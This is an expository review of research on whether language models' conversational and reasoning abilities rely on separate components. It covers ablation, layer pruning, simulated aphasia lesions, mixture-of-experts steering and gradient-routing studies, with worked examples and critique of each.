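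Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, found interference between conversation and reasoning without training any models. They gave eight models 800 travel problems, such as working out a ticket price or the shortest walk between sights. Each problem appeared once as a separate task and once, with the same data, as the last question in a conversation with a travel assistant. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on the separate tasks and much lower in the conversation.

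In one example, the user wants the last train that reaches London before sunset. When given the separate task, the model correctly chose the 17:59. In the conversation, it chose the 19:59, which arrives at 21:27. It wrote that sunset was at 21:20, although its instructions gave sunset as 19:57, and the train would have arrived too late even for the invented time.

Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Adding a few earlier turns to the separate task lowered the scores, and merging the conversation into a single request raised them. Removing the tools for searching and booking often helped, while telling the models to act as travel assistants made about half of them worse. In conversation, the models also wrote shorter replies and tended to answer first and justify the answer afterwards.

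Since the weights were the same in both settings, overwriting can't explain the drop. The shorter replies suggest that in conversation the models skipped working they would normally have written down. But an instruction to take more time over reasoning helped only some models and didn't make their replies longer. The earlier turns might also have drawn attention away from the relevant data, which would be a more internal kind of interference. Letting the same models write out their working in a hidden draft before each reply would help to distinguish these explanations. If the scores then matched those on the separate tasks, the cause would be the short replies rather than components that conversation and reasoning have to share.

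## What happens when damage spreads across many layers?

If conversation and reasoning share many components, heavy damage should ruin both. Light damage might ruin neither, because the rest of a model can often make up for a small loss. Any difference between the two abilities would then show only at intermediate amounts of damage, yet many ablation studies report a single amount. Increasing the damage gradually, from one attention head to half of a model's layers, shows how much their conclusions depend on the amount chosen.

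### Self-repair after small ablations

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind disabled one attention layer at a time while a model recalled facts. When they did, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. This was surprising because the model's developers had not switched parts off at random during training, which is sometimes done to teach a model to cope with missing parts.

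Measuring self-repair takes two numbers. Because the running representation is a sum, a researcher can work out how much one head adds to the right token's score by itself. This is the head's direct effect. The researcher then ablates the head and sees how far the score really falls:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{actual fall in the score}$$

If a head adds 2.0 points to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.8, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.2 points, or 60% of the loss.

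In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary training text. In several model families and sizes, the rest of the model partly made up for the missing head, which is called self-repair. The amount varied a lot between prompts and was sometimes more than the head had contributed. Normalisation alone restored up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 2 points to a token's score, everything else adds 8, and removing the head shrinks the model's internal representation by 5%. Normalisation divides by the size of that representation, so the other contributions rise to about 8.4 and the score falls by about 1.6 instead of 2. Some of the remaining repair came from neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less once the head is gone.

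Self-repair can hide a component's role completely. If two heads can each supply the same number to a calculation, removing only one of them may have no effect. Finding such backups means removing heads together, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so nobody can test them all. Self-repair could also create a false dissociation. If the parts used for conversation have backups and the parts used for reasoning don't, small ablations will impair only reasoning, making it seem that only reasoning depends on particular components.

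In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found that damaging a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model caused no detectable language symptoms. When they zeroed a quarter of the weights in the MLP's gate projection in several layers at once, 41% of responses got stuck in repetition. The same damage to the key projection had almost no effect (2%).

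### Removing whole layers

Engineers remove layers to make models cheaper to run, which they call layer pruning. One common method, Block Influence, picks the layers that change the running representation least. For a layer that turns $h$ into $h'$:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h' \rVert}$$

A layer that turns $(10, 0)$ into $(10, 1)$ has an influence of only 0.005, so it would be among the first removed. But if the answer depends on the second number, removing that layer loses the change that the answer depends on.

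In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and colleagues found that some models could lose up to half of their layers, mostly deep ones, with little loss on question answering. One of their main tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects. But the models got steadily worse at predicting ordinary text as they lost more layers. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026), Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues argue that either the missing layers contributed nothing to understanding language or MMLU doesn't measure it. The second seems more likely, since picking one of four options takes a single token, and a model may recognise an answer it could no longer work out.

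Accuracy falls much sooner on problems that need long solutions. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) plotted the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, against the number of layers removed. Accuracy on MMLU declined gradually, while accuracy on AIME 2024 was near zero once 10% of the layers were removed. The effect of removing a single layer is less clear. The introduction describes a collapse on AIME after the loss of one layer, but in a later experiment that capped reasoning at 8,192 tokens, the model with one layer missing still mostly improved when it had more tokens for reasoning. With two or three layers missing, extra tokens hardly helped.

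The researchers also ran the pruned model up to 32 times on each AIME problem. If pruning had only made slips more common, repeated attempts should have recovered much of the loss. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. A large gap remained when two or more layers were removed, so the model had probably become almost unable to solve some problems. Slips alone could still explain this if the solutions are long enough for slips to push the chance of success per attempt below 1%.

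Long answers also became less coherent. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one layer missing correctly found the prime 17 in an AIME problem. It then repeated the true statement that 17 divides 83521 − 17 until the answer ended. A grammar test wouldn't detect this fault, because every sentence is grammatical.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, came closer to measuring fluency and reasoning after the same damage. They removed one layer at a time from three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on GSM8K mathematics problems, code writing and short news summaries. Removing certain layers sharply lowered the mathematics and code scores, while the summaries mostly held up. In the Qwen and Llama models, removing layers near those drops left the text largely free of repetition.

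One pruned model calculated that Gary has 4 × 8 = 32 chickens, then multiplied by 6 eggs a day and by 7 days. It gave 32 × 6 as 364 and 364 × 7 as 2,448. Both products are wrong, and the answer should be 1,344.

To isolate arithmetic, researchers checked only the first token of the model's answer to questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?". The Llama model's accuracy fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle, even though the model had no long solution to write. Small errors that compound over many steps therefore can't be the whole explanation for the loss of accuracy. Nepal and colleagues found that layer 23 of the Qwen model was the most important for mathematics, but removing it also caused many more unmatched brackets in code. The layer may do something more general than arithmetic, such as keeping track of the parts of an expression.

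The Mistral model showed the opposite pattern. It became much more repetitive without layer 24, but its scores didn't drop. This looks like the other half of a double dissociation, but it comes from a different model, and the repetition began after the model had given a valid answer. The model had lost the ability to stop, which is a narrower fault than losing fluency.

Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy on the arithmetic questions from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning on the intact models' own answers raised it only to 51.1%. Scores on GSM8K fell even further. The Llama model dropped from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining all its remaining weights on GSM8K solutions brought it back to 51.5%. The Qwen model dropped from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Another Llama model, trained on about 94 billion tokens after losing half its layers, still scored only 23.9% after further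 fine-tuning. Multiple-choice scores recovered much better, to about 90% of the original level in the best case.

Some of this contrast may come from how the layers were chosen. Researchers usually compute Block Influence on ordinary web text, so a layer that mainly serves arithmetic would get a low score and probably be removed early. But removing the last layers without measuring anything also did more lasting harm to reasoning than to multiple choice, so the selection method isn't the only cause. If layers that do little for web text turn out to matter for arithmetic, that is also mild evidence of specialisation.

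### Simulated aphasia

Other researchers damage models and compare the results with aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out grammatical words but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If damage to different components reproduced the two conditions, the result would separate grammatical fluency from meaning, which is a narrower division than that between conversation and reasoning.

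Fridriksson and colleagues, at the University of South Carolina, tested a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images. They multiplied randomly chosen weights in one layer by random factors, then asked the model to name pictures and complete sentences. A version of the study has since appeared in the journal *Patterns*, according to the Russian news report *Нейросетям устроили искусственный инсульт. ИИ начал забывать, как говорить* (Antipov, 2026).

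When the damage affected 10% to 20% of a layer, with little noise, the model made almost no mistakes. At 30% to 50%, it mostly gave wrong words, some of them related in meaning to the right one. At 60% to 90%, it increasingly gave no usable answer.

For each damaged version of the language model, they then used a statistical model, fitted to patients' data, to predict which brain areas would be damaged in a person who made the same errors. The abstract mentions 410 patients, but the analyses used 214 for naming and 184 for sentence completion. They compared each prediction with the real brain damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar. The match was closer than the average for randomly chosen patients in 67% of the naming conditions and 68% of the sentence conditions.

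This is much weaker evidence about language models than it sounds. The prediction and the comparison both came from the same group of patients, and only a list of error rates came from the language model. Any list within the human range, even a random one, would probably match better than chance, because patients with similar errors tend to have similar damage. Running the analysis on random error rates would show how much of the 67% depends on the model.

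A follow-up on the same model suggests that its errors depend more on how much damage it has than on which units are damaged. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) searched 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level for ones that reproduced each of 278 patients' errors. They matched all seven types of response for 79.5% of the patients. Restricting the damage to units a localiser had picked out changed the share of good matches by only about one percentage point. But even the lowest noise level changed the sign of about 18% of the affected weights, which may have erased finer distinctions between units.

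Roll and colleagues compared components more systematically, using 112,426 outputs from five models with about 1 billion parameters each. They zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of one weight matrix in one layer and had another language model check the responses for symptoms of aphasia. Damage to MLPs led to more vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention led to relatively more problems with fluency and word sounds. The damaged models didn't resemble patients much. They got stuck in repetition in 43.4% of responses, compared with 10.9% for people with and without aphasia. Their meaning was unclear in 14.4% of responses, compared with 45.2% for people.

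In these models, the difference between attention and MLPs grew with the damage. The distance between their symptom profiles was 3.73 percentage points on average and 8.05 when the whole matrix was set to zero. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that heavy damage removes distinctions, because one matrix is a small part of a model. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gate projection in one layer holds about 1.4% of the weights.

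Equal percentages don't mean equal damage either, because that gate projection has four times as many weights as the query projection and sixteen times as many as the key projection. Roll and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing attention and MLP damage that produced similar numbers of symptoms, and the symptom profiles still differed.

Roll and colleagues also found that damaging the down projection caused more symptoms than damaging either of the other two MLP projections. Only partial damage can produce this difference, because zeroing a projection completely, as in Shao and Wu's destruction test, gives the same network whichever of the three is zeroed.

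Damage in the last 30% of the layers caused hardly any language symptoms. Layer 23 of the 28-layer Qwen model, which matters a lot for mathematics and brackets, is in that range. The models and tests differ, but together the results suggest that losing a late layer can harm calculation while leaving language fairly intact.

### Does targeted damage stay selective?

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared targeted damage with random damage of the same size. They fine-tuned two models on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked units by how much they contributed to learning each kind of speech. One was a dense model, in which every MLP neuron works on every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which has 64 small MLPs, called experts, in each layer and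 uses 8 of them for each token.

Starting again from intact models, the researchers replaced the weights of between 0.5% and 2% of the units with random numbers. In the mixture-of-experts model, 2% is about 20 of the 1,024 experts. They measured the effect with a text version of a standard aphasia test, scored out of 100. Targeted damage lowered the score more than random damage did, most clearly at 2%, though both lowered it.

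In the dense model, damage to the Broca units and damage to the Wernicke units soon produced similarly low scores. In the mixture-of-experts model, the gap between them widened. A single total score can show that one kind of damage did more harm, but not whether the two caused different problems. The random comparison is also weaker for experts, because the model uses some experts more than others and a random set of the same size may do less of the processing. Choosing random experts that the model uses as often as the selected ones would be fairer.

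*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), a study led from the University of Southern California, tests more strictly whether the type of damage is real. It used a program trained on patients' speech to guide a search for attention heads. The search ablated each head alone and ranked the heads by how much the result resembled the target condition. Starting from the top of the ranking, it added heads to the ablated set until the program gave that condition a probability above 50%, then restored any heads that weren't needed.

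The search found suitable sets of heads in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. In one attempt, ablating 101 of Llama-2-13B's 1,600 heads reduced its retelling of Cinderella to a broken sentence, although it still answered that it knew the story. But the Broca and Wernicke sets for the same model and task overlapped, with a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set also appearing in the larger one. On new prompts, the damaged models showed the intended type of impairment in only 1 of 184 answers. They still performed badly, answering a median of 4 out of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 before the damage.

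So the ablations did general harm, and the apparent type showed up only on the text used in the search. A researcher who tested the damaged models only on that text would have reported two separate circuits. Adding a direction computed from patients' transcripts worked better, producing the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts. This fits the earlier point that an ability may correspond to a pattern across many units rather than to its own set of units.

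### A core that every language needs

The number of weights removed is a poor measure of how much damage was done. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that mattered for English, Chinese and French together, and for weights that mattered mainly for one of them. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient during fine-tuning in each language, then set the top 1% of each group to zero.

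Removing the shared core destroyed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ability to predict text. They measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token of the real text. Perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have produced a perplexity of only about 152,000, so the damaged model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

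Removing weights specific to one language had milder, graded effects, and the model still worked. Its internal representations of the three languages stayed separate, but it became worse at predicting the brain activity of people listening to a story in the language whose weights were removed. After the core ablation, the representations of the three languages partly merged, and classifiers could recover less information about sentence structure from them.

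The core ablation can't show whether the three languages are separate, because it leaves nothing to compare. The same would happen with reasoning and conversation if both used such a core. Christ and colleagues avoided this problem by sparing weights that also mattered for reading or general knowledge. Their result therefore shows that some weights matter more for mathematics than for reading, but not that the model can do mathematics without the weights it needs for reading.

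### Which claims depend on the dose

Low doses of well-chosen damage can harm one ability and spare another. High doses harm everything, and the difference disappears. This pattern alone doesn't show that a model has separate components, as a made-up model with no specialised parts illustrates. Suppose that reasoning and conversation both get worse as layers are removed, but reasoning falls to half its normal score at 2% and conversation only at 8%:

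$$R(d) = \frac{100}{1 + (d/2)^4}, \qquad C(d) = \frac{100}{1 + (d/8)^4}$$

| Share of layers removed, $d$ | Reasoning | Conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 100 | 6 |
| 2% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 4% | 6 | 94 | 88 |
| 8% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 16% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Reasoning is more fragile than conversation in this model. A researcher who removed 4% of the layers would therefore find reasoning much more impaired than conversation and report a striking dissociation, while one who removed 16% would find both impaired and report that the abilities are inseparable.

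Comparing ablations that do equal harm would be more informative than comparing ablations of equal size. A researcher could adjust a targeted ablation and a random one until each lowered the conversation score by 5 points, then compare how much each lowered the reasoning score. Roll and colleagues similarly matched attention and MLP ablations by number of symptoms, but they didn't test multi-step reasoning.

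Shao and Wu's conclusions about conversation depend heavily on the number of layers they damaged, which they limited to 26. Their model could still write a paragraph without attention in those layers, but attention might matter for conversation if it were removed from more of them. The model produced nonsense without MLPs, but that doesn't show that the MLP in any one layer is essential. Shrestha and colleagues removed whole layers, including the MLPs, and many of the models could still write a reasonable summary.

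Han and colleagues' double dissociation between language and formal reasoning is stronger evidence of separation, because one ability being easier to disrupt than the other can't explain it. But the separation weakened as they selected more neurons, so the result supports a claim that small sets of neurons are specialised, not that everything each ability uses is separate.

The finding that certain layers matter most for mathematics comes from experiments that removed one layer at a time. This method identifies layers whose loss the model can't easily compensate for, but it may miss layers whose function others can take over. Removing pairs of layers, where removing either one alone seems harmless, could test this. If the model then failed at mathematics but could still summarize text, that would show that more layers matter for mathematics than removing them one at a time reveals.

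## Can the two abilities be separated by design?

The partial separation that Han and colleagues found between neurons for language and neurons for formal reasoning arose during training, without anyone planning it. Brains may have specialised areas partly to save energy. Training a language model does not penalise active neurons, so Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy.

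Engineers can also build in a separation, either by assigning jobs to different parts of a model or by controlling which parts learn from which text. A working model of this kind proves that separation is possible, but it isn't evidence about whether ordinary models, which are trained differently, separate the two abilities.

### How mixture-of-experts models divide their work

Many large models already contain the small MLPs called experts. In each layer, a router selects a few of them for each token:

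1. The router multiplies the running representation at the token's position by a small matrix, which gives every expert a score.
2. It keeps the experts with the highest scores. DeepSeek-R1 keeps 8 of 256 in each layer, and Qwen3-235B keeps 8 of 128.
3. It turns their scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The layer runs only those experts and adds up their outputs according to the weights.

For a token $x$ and a set $S$ of selected experts, the output is

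$$h_x = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, E_i(x).$$

If the router kept two experts with scores of 2 and 1, softmax would give them weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

The purpose is to reduce computation. OLMoE, the model in the aphasia study by Wang and colleagues, has about 7 billion weights but uses only about 1 billion of them on each token.

Nothing in this arrangement makes experts specialise in human categories such as language and logic, and part of it discourages them from doing so. Developers usually train the router to use all the experts about equally, since idle experts waste memory. When a model uses 8 of 64 experts per token, equal use means that each expert handles an eighth of all tokens. If mathematics made up 2% of the training text, an expert that handled only mathematics would be used too little, so it would have to process other text as well. A single expert couldn't handle all the grammar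 either, because every sentence needs grammar and each expert processes only a fraction of the text.

The router also makes a new selection in every layer, and there are about 400 trillion ways to pick 8 experts from 256. An ability could therefore correspond to a combination of experts that each do many other things.

Experts can also make damage look more local than it is. Disabling an expert affects only the tokens the router sends to it, whatever it does with them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the local effects of damage in such models may partly reflect the routing rather than separate functions.

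### Strengthening two experts in DeepSeek-R1

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, looked for experts tied to reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Both models write a marker before they start to reason and another when they finish. The researchers measured how closely each expert's activity was associated with the opening marker:

$$\text{nPMI} = \frac{\log_2\!\left(\dfrac{k/M}{K/T}\right)}{\log_2(T/k)}$$

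Here $M$ is the number of answers, each with one opening marker, and $T$ is their total number of tokens. The expert was active at $k$ of the markers and at $K$ tokens overall. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the expert was active at the markers and nowhere else. The researchers then subtracted the expert's scores for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively", which often signals a change of approach.

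R1's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024 totalled about 277,000 tokens. An expert active at all 30 opening markers and at 3% of tokens overall would score about 0.4. One active only at the markers would score 1, even though it did nothing while the model wrote out its reasoning. The measure therefore favours experts that help start the reasoning, or merely handle the marker, over experts that carry out the steps.

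The researchers multiplied the weights of the top-ranked experts whenever the router selected them. They tried 45 combinations of one to five experts and nine multipliers on AIME 2024. With the two top experts and a multiplier of 64, R1 solved 25 of the 30 problems, up from 22. As a control, they applied the same range of multipliers to two randomly chosen experts, and R1 solved between 19 and 23.

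The best of 45 settings tested on 30 problems would probably beat the original model even if the changes did nothing useful, so the results on new problems matter more. On AIME 2025, that setting raised R1's score from 19 to 22 problems. A similar pair of experts raised Qwen3-235B's score from 20 to 22, though it had made no difference on AIME 2024. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the two experts chosen for mathematics lowered R1's physics score from 91.9% to 89.5%, raised its chemistry score from 49.5% to 50.4% and left its biology score unchanged.

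Adding an instruction to the prompt also raised R1's AIME 2025 score to 22, as did discouraging the model from writing words such as "Alternatively". The two experts therefore look like another way to control how the model approaches a problem, much like the word "To" in the work of Sinii and colleagues. Wang and colleagues call the "cognitive expert" a hypothetical construct, with no theory to support it.

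They also checked whether the change harmed R1's answers to general requests. On 50 queries from ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, R1 scored 91% before the change and 92% after, as rated by another language model. So there is no sign that strengthening these experts made R1 worse at conversation, though 50 queries could easily miss a small loss. Disabling the two experts and testing both abilities would have shown whether either ability depends on those experts.

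### A model with four assigned experts

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues built a model called MiCRo and assigned its experts' functions in advance. This design is in line with Mahowald and colleagues' proposal that models may need specialised mechanisms.

They started from small pretrained models and made four copies of every layer. Each copy became an expert named after a function of a brain network: language, logic (the multiple demand network), social reasoning (the theory of mind network) and world knowledge (the default mode network, which is active during rest, memory and imagination). Unlike most experts, each has its own attention as well as an MLP. In each layer, the router sends a token to only one expert.

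Training had three stages:

1. The researchers collected 3,055 problems with worked solutions, about a thousand each for logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. OpenAI's o1 wrote many of the solutions, and another model, GPT-4o, assigned every sentence to one of the four experts. The experts then trained on the sentences assigned to them.
2. The researchers froze the experts and trained the router on the same solutions, so that it learned to make similar assignments by itself.
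3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 examples of requests and replies, the fine-tuning data from Tulu 3, without telling it which expert to use.

The first two stages used about 0.3% as many examples as the last, but the division remained after the last stage. In the version built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, early layers sent most tokens to the language expert. Later layers sent competition mathematics mainly to the logic expert and requests that called for empathy mainly to the social expert. For word problems from GSM8K, the model used both the logic and world experts, which the researchers attribute to the need to keep track of the people and objects in the story.

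Removing the logic expert sharply lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, while removing the social expert slightly raised it. Removing the language expert lowered scores on nearly every test, often to the level of guessing. MATH scores fell less, probably because the problems contain so many formulas.

This is mostly a single dissociation. The model can lose logic and keep much of the rest, but unlike the patients G.S. and S.A., it can't lose language and keep reasoning in general. A likely reason is that the logic expert depends on the language expert's output, if nearly every token passes through the language expert in the early layers. A logic expert that received the symbols of an equation directly would be closer to the arrangement in the brain.

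The boundaries between the other experts were less clear. Removing the world expert also hurt performance on social problems in BBH, a collection of difficult tasks. In a version built on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, removing single experts had clear effects on mathematics but not on the tested parts of BBH and MMLU.

Researchers can also favour an expert by switching others off. With only the language and logic experts active, MiCRo answered a personal message coherently but with little empathy. The published examples are striking, but they don't measure how reliably the tone changes.

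MiCRo can also be used to test the localisers, because it is known in advance which expert each one should pick out. The language localiser mostly picked out units in the language expert, and the localiser based on hard and easy arithmetic mostly picked out units in the logic expert. So the method can find reasoning units in a model that has a part trained for reasoning, which makes its failures in ordinary models a little more informative. But the theory of mind localiser, which uses ten pairs of stories, largely missed the social expert.

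### What the division costs in accuracy

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared MiCRo with an ordinary model trained on the same data, and with a model that had four experts but whose first stage assigned sentences to them at random. These are some of the scores for the two Llama versions, in percent:

| Test | 1 billion: ordinary | Random experts | MiCRo | 3 billion: ordinary | Random experts | MiCRo |
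|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.8 | 30.5 | 34.7 | 58.0 | 51.6 | 57.2 |
| MATH | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 14.4 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| MMLU | 29.7 | 27.1 | 31.2 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| BBH | 30.4 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 42.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.3 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 73.0 |

The abstract says MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable models, but for these two base models it scored below the ordinary model on 14 of 16 tests, usually by a few points or less. Two smaller versions beat their ordinary counterparts on about half the tests, and the OLMo version averaged a point higher. After preference tuning, both 1-billion-parameter versions were also slightly ahead.

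MiCRo did better against random experts, beating them on 12 of the 16 tests in the Llama versions. Dividing a small model into experts seems to lower its performance, and dividing it sensibly seems to recover much of the loss.

MiCRo is the "same size" as the ordinary model only in that it does roughly as much computation per token. It stores four copies of every layer, so the 1-billion-parameter version takes up more memory than the ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama. That Llama scores 58.0 on GSM8K, compared with 34.7 for the 1-billion-parameter MiCRo.

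The researchers also tried the more usual design, in which experts have separate MLPs but share attention. With this design, the same training produced the intended division in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, only part of it in two smaller models, and none of it in models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Separate attention evidently helped, but nobody knows whether MiCRo's own division would last in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

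### Controlling where a model learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a different way to build in a separation. The model can use all its parts when it processes text, but only chosen parts learn from it. In its simplest form, the rule for updating the weights $\theta_r$ in region $r$ is

$$\theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r - \eta\, m_r(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_r}.$$

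Here $L(x)$ is the model's error on the text $x$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The mask $m_r(x)$ is 1 if the region may learn from that text and 0 otherwise. Cloud and colleagues applied the masks to gradients as they passed back through selected layers, which has a similar but less strict effect.

In their simplest demonstration, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. Images of 0 to 4 trained one half of the 32 numbers and images of 5 to 9 trained the other, with a penalty that encouraged the network to use few of the numbers at a time. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

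They then trained a 303-million-parameter language model so that, across 13 of its 20 layers, the word "California" could affect only one entry of the running representation. Increasing that entry made the model write about California. The entry also came to represent related words, such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon", although they had not applied the restriction to those words. They call this effect absorption, and it matters in practice because nobody can label every sentence on a subject.

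Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, adapted the method to remove dangerous knowledge. In one experiment, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in every layer for Spanish, trained the model on Spanish and English stories, and then set the reserved parts to zero. When some of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, this removed more of the model's Spanish than leaving the labelled ones out of training did, but the model's English was slightly worse.

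They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed general learning by 6%. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. In 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* extended the idea to reinforcement learning. It used two adapters, one to keep and one to discard. When a check detects unwanted behaviour, only the second adapter learns from it, at double strength.

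This method could produce the kind of plug-in that Shao and Wu hoped to find already in place. But reasoning and conversation would be harder to separate than Spanish and English. Researchers can sort stories by language, whereas a worked solution is both English prose and mathematics. If solutions were used to train only a "reasoning" region, that region would learn their grammar too, and the model might end up with two language systems. Chat text would also teach the conversation region some reasoning.

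Shilov and colleagues' method also separates the parts in only one direction. The model is trained on labelled general text with the reserved parts switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The reserved parts are trained on the text to be forgotten with everything else switched on, so they can depend on the rest. A reasoning region built this way might be removable without much harm to conversation, but it probably couldn't reason without the rest of the model.

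### Does separation help?

The strongest practical reason to separate the two abilities is that they can interfere with each other. In the first version of the MiCRo study, the researchers removed the expert they thought least relevant to each test. GSM8K scores rose from 34.7 to 39.0 in the Llama version and from 45.5 to 47.6 in the OLMo version. But the average gains over seven tests were only 1.1 and 0.5 points, and a model in ordinary use would need a way to choose which expert to remove.

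Separation should also make a model easier to inspect, since anyone can see which expert handled each token. But an expert's name describes only its first 3,055 training examples, and it could have learned other things from the 939,000 that followed. Routing stayed stable during this later training, so the same kinds of token still went to the same experts, though the experts could have begun processing them differently. The removal tests are better evidence that the experts still did the same work.

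Strict separation is hardest for tasks that need both abilities. To find the last train before sunset, as in Kartáč and colleagues' travel problems, a model has to understand the request, find and compare the relevant times, and write a suitable reply. MiCRo handles such tasks because its experts share information even though they have separate weights. When the logic expert processes a token, it can attend to every earlier token, including those the language expert processed.

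Using two experts per token instead of one had mixed results. It raised the OLMo version's average from 38.7 to 39.7 but lowered the Llama version's from 36.3 to 35.4, with GSM8K falling from 34.7 to 27.9. MiCRo's last training stage used one expert per token, so the problem may be unfamiliar input rather than a limit on how well experts can be combined.

These reasoning tests all consist of separate questions, so they don't show how the model would do in a long conversation. Researchers could give MiCRo and its ordinary counterpart the travel problems both as separate tasks and within a conversation. This would show whether separating the abilities reduces the interference between them or makes them harder to use together.
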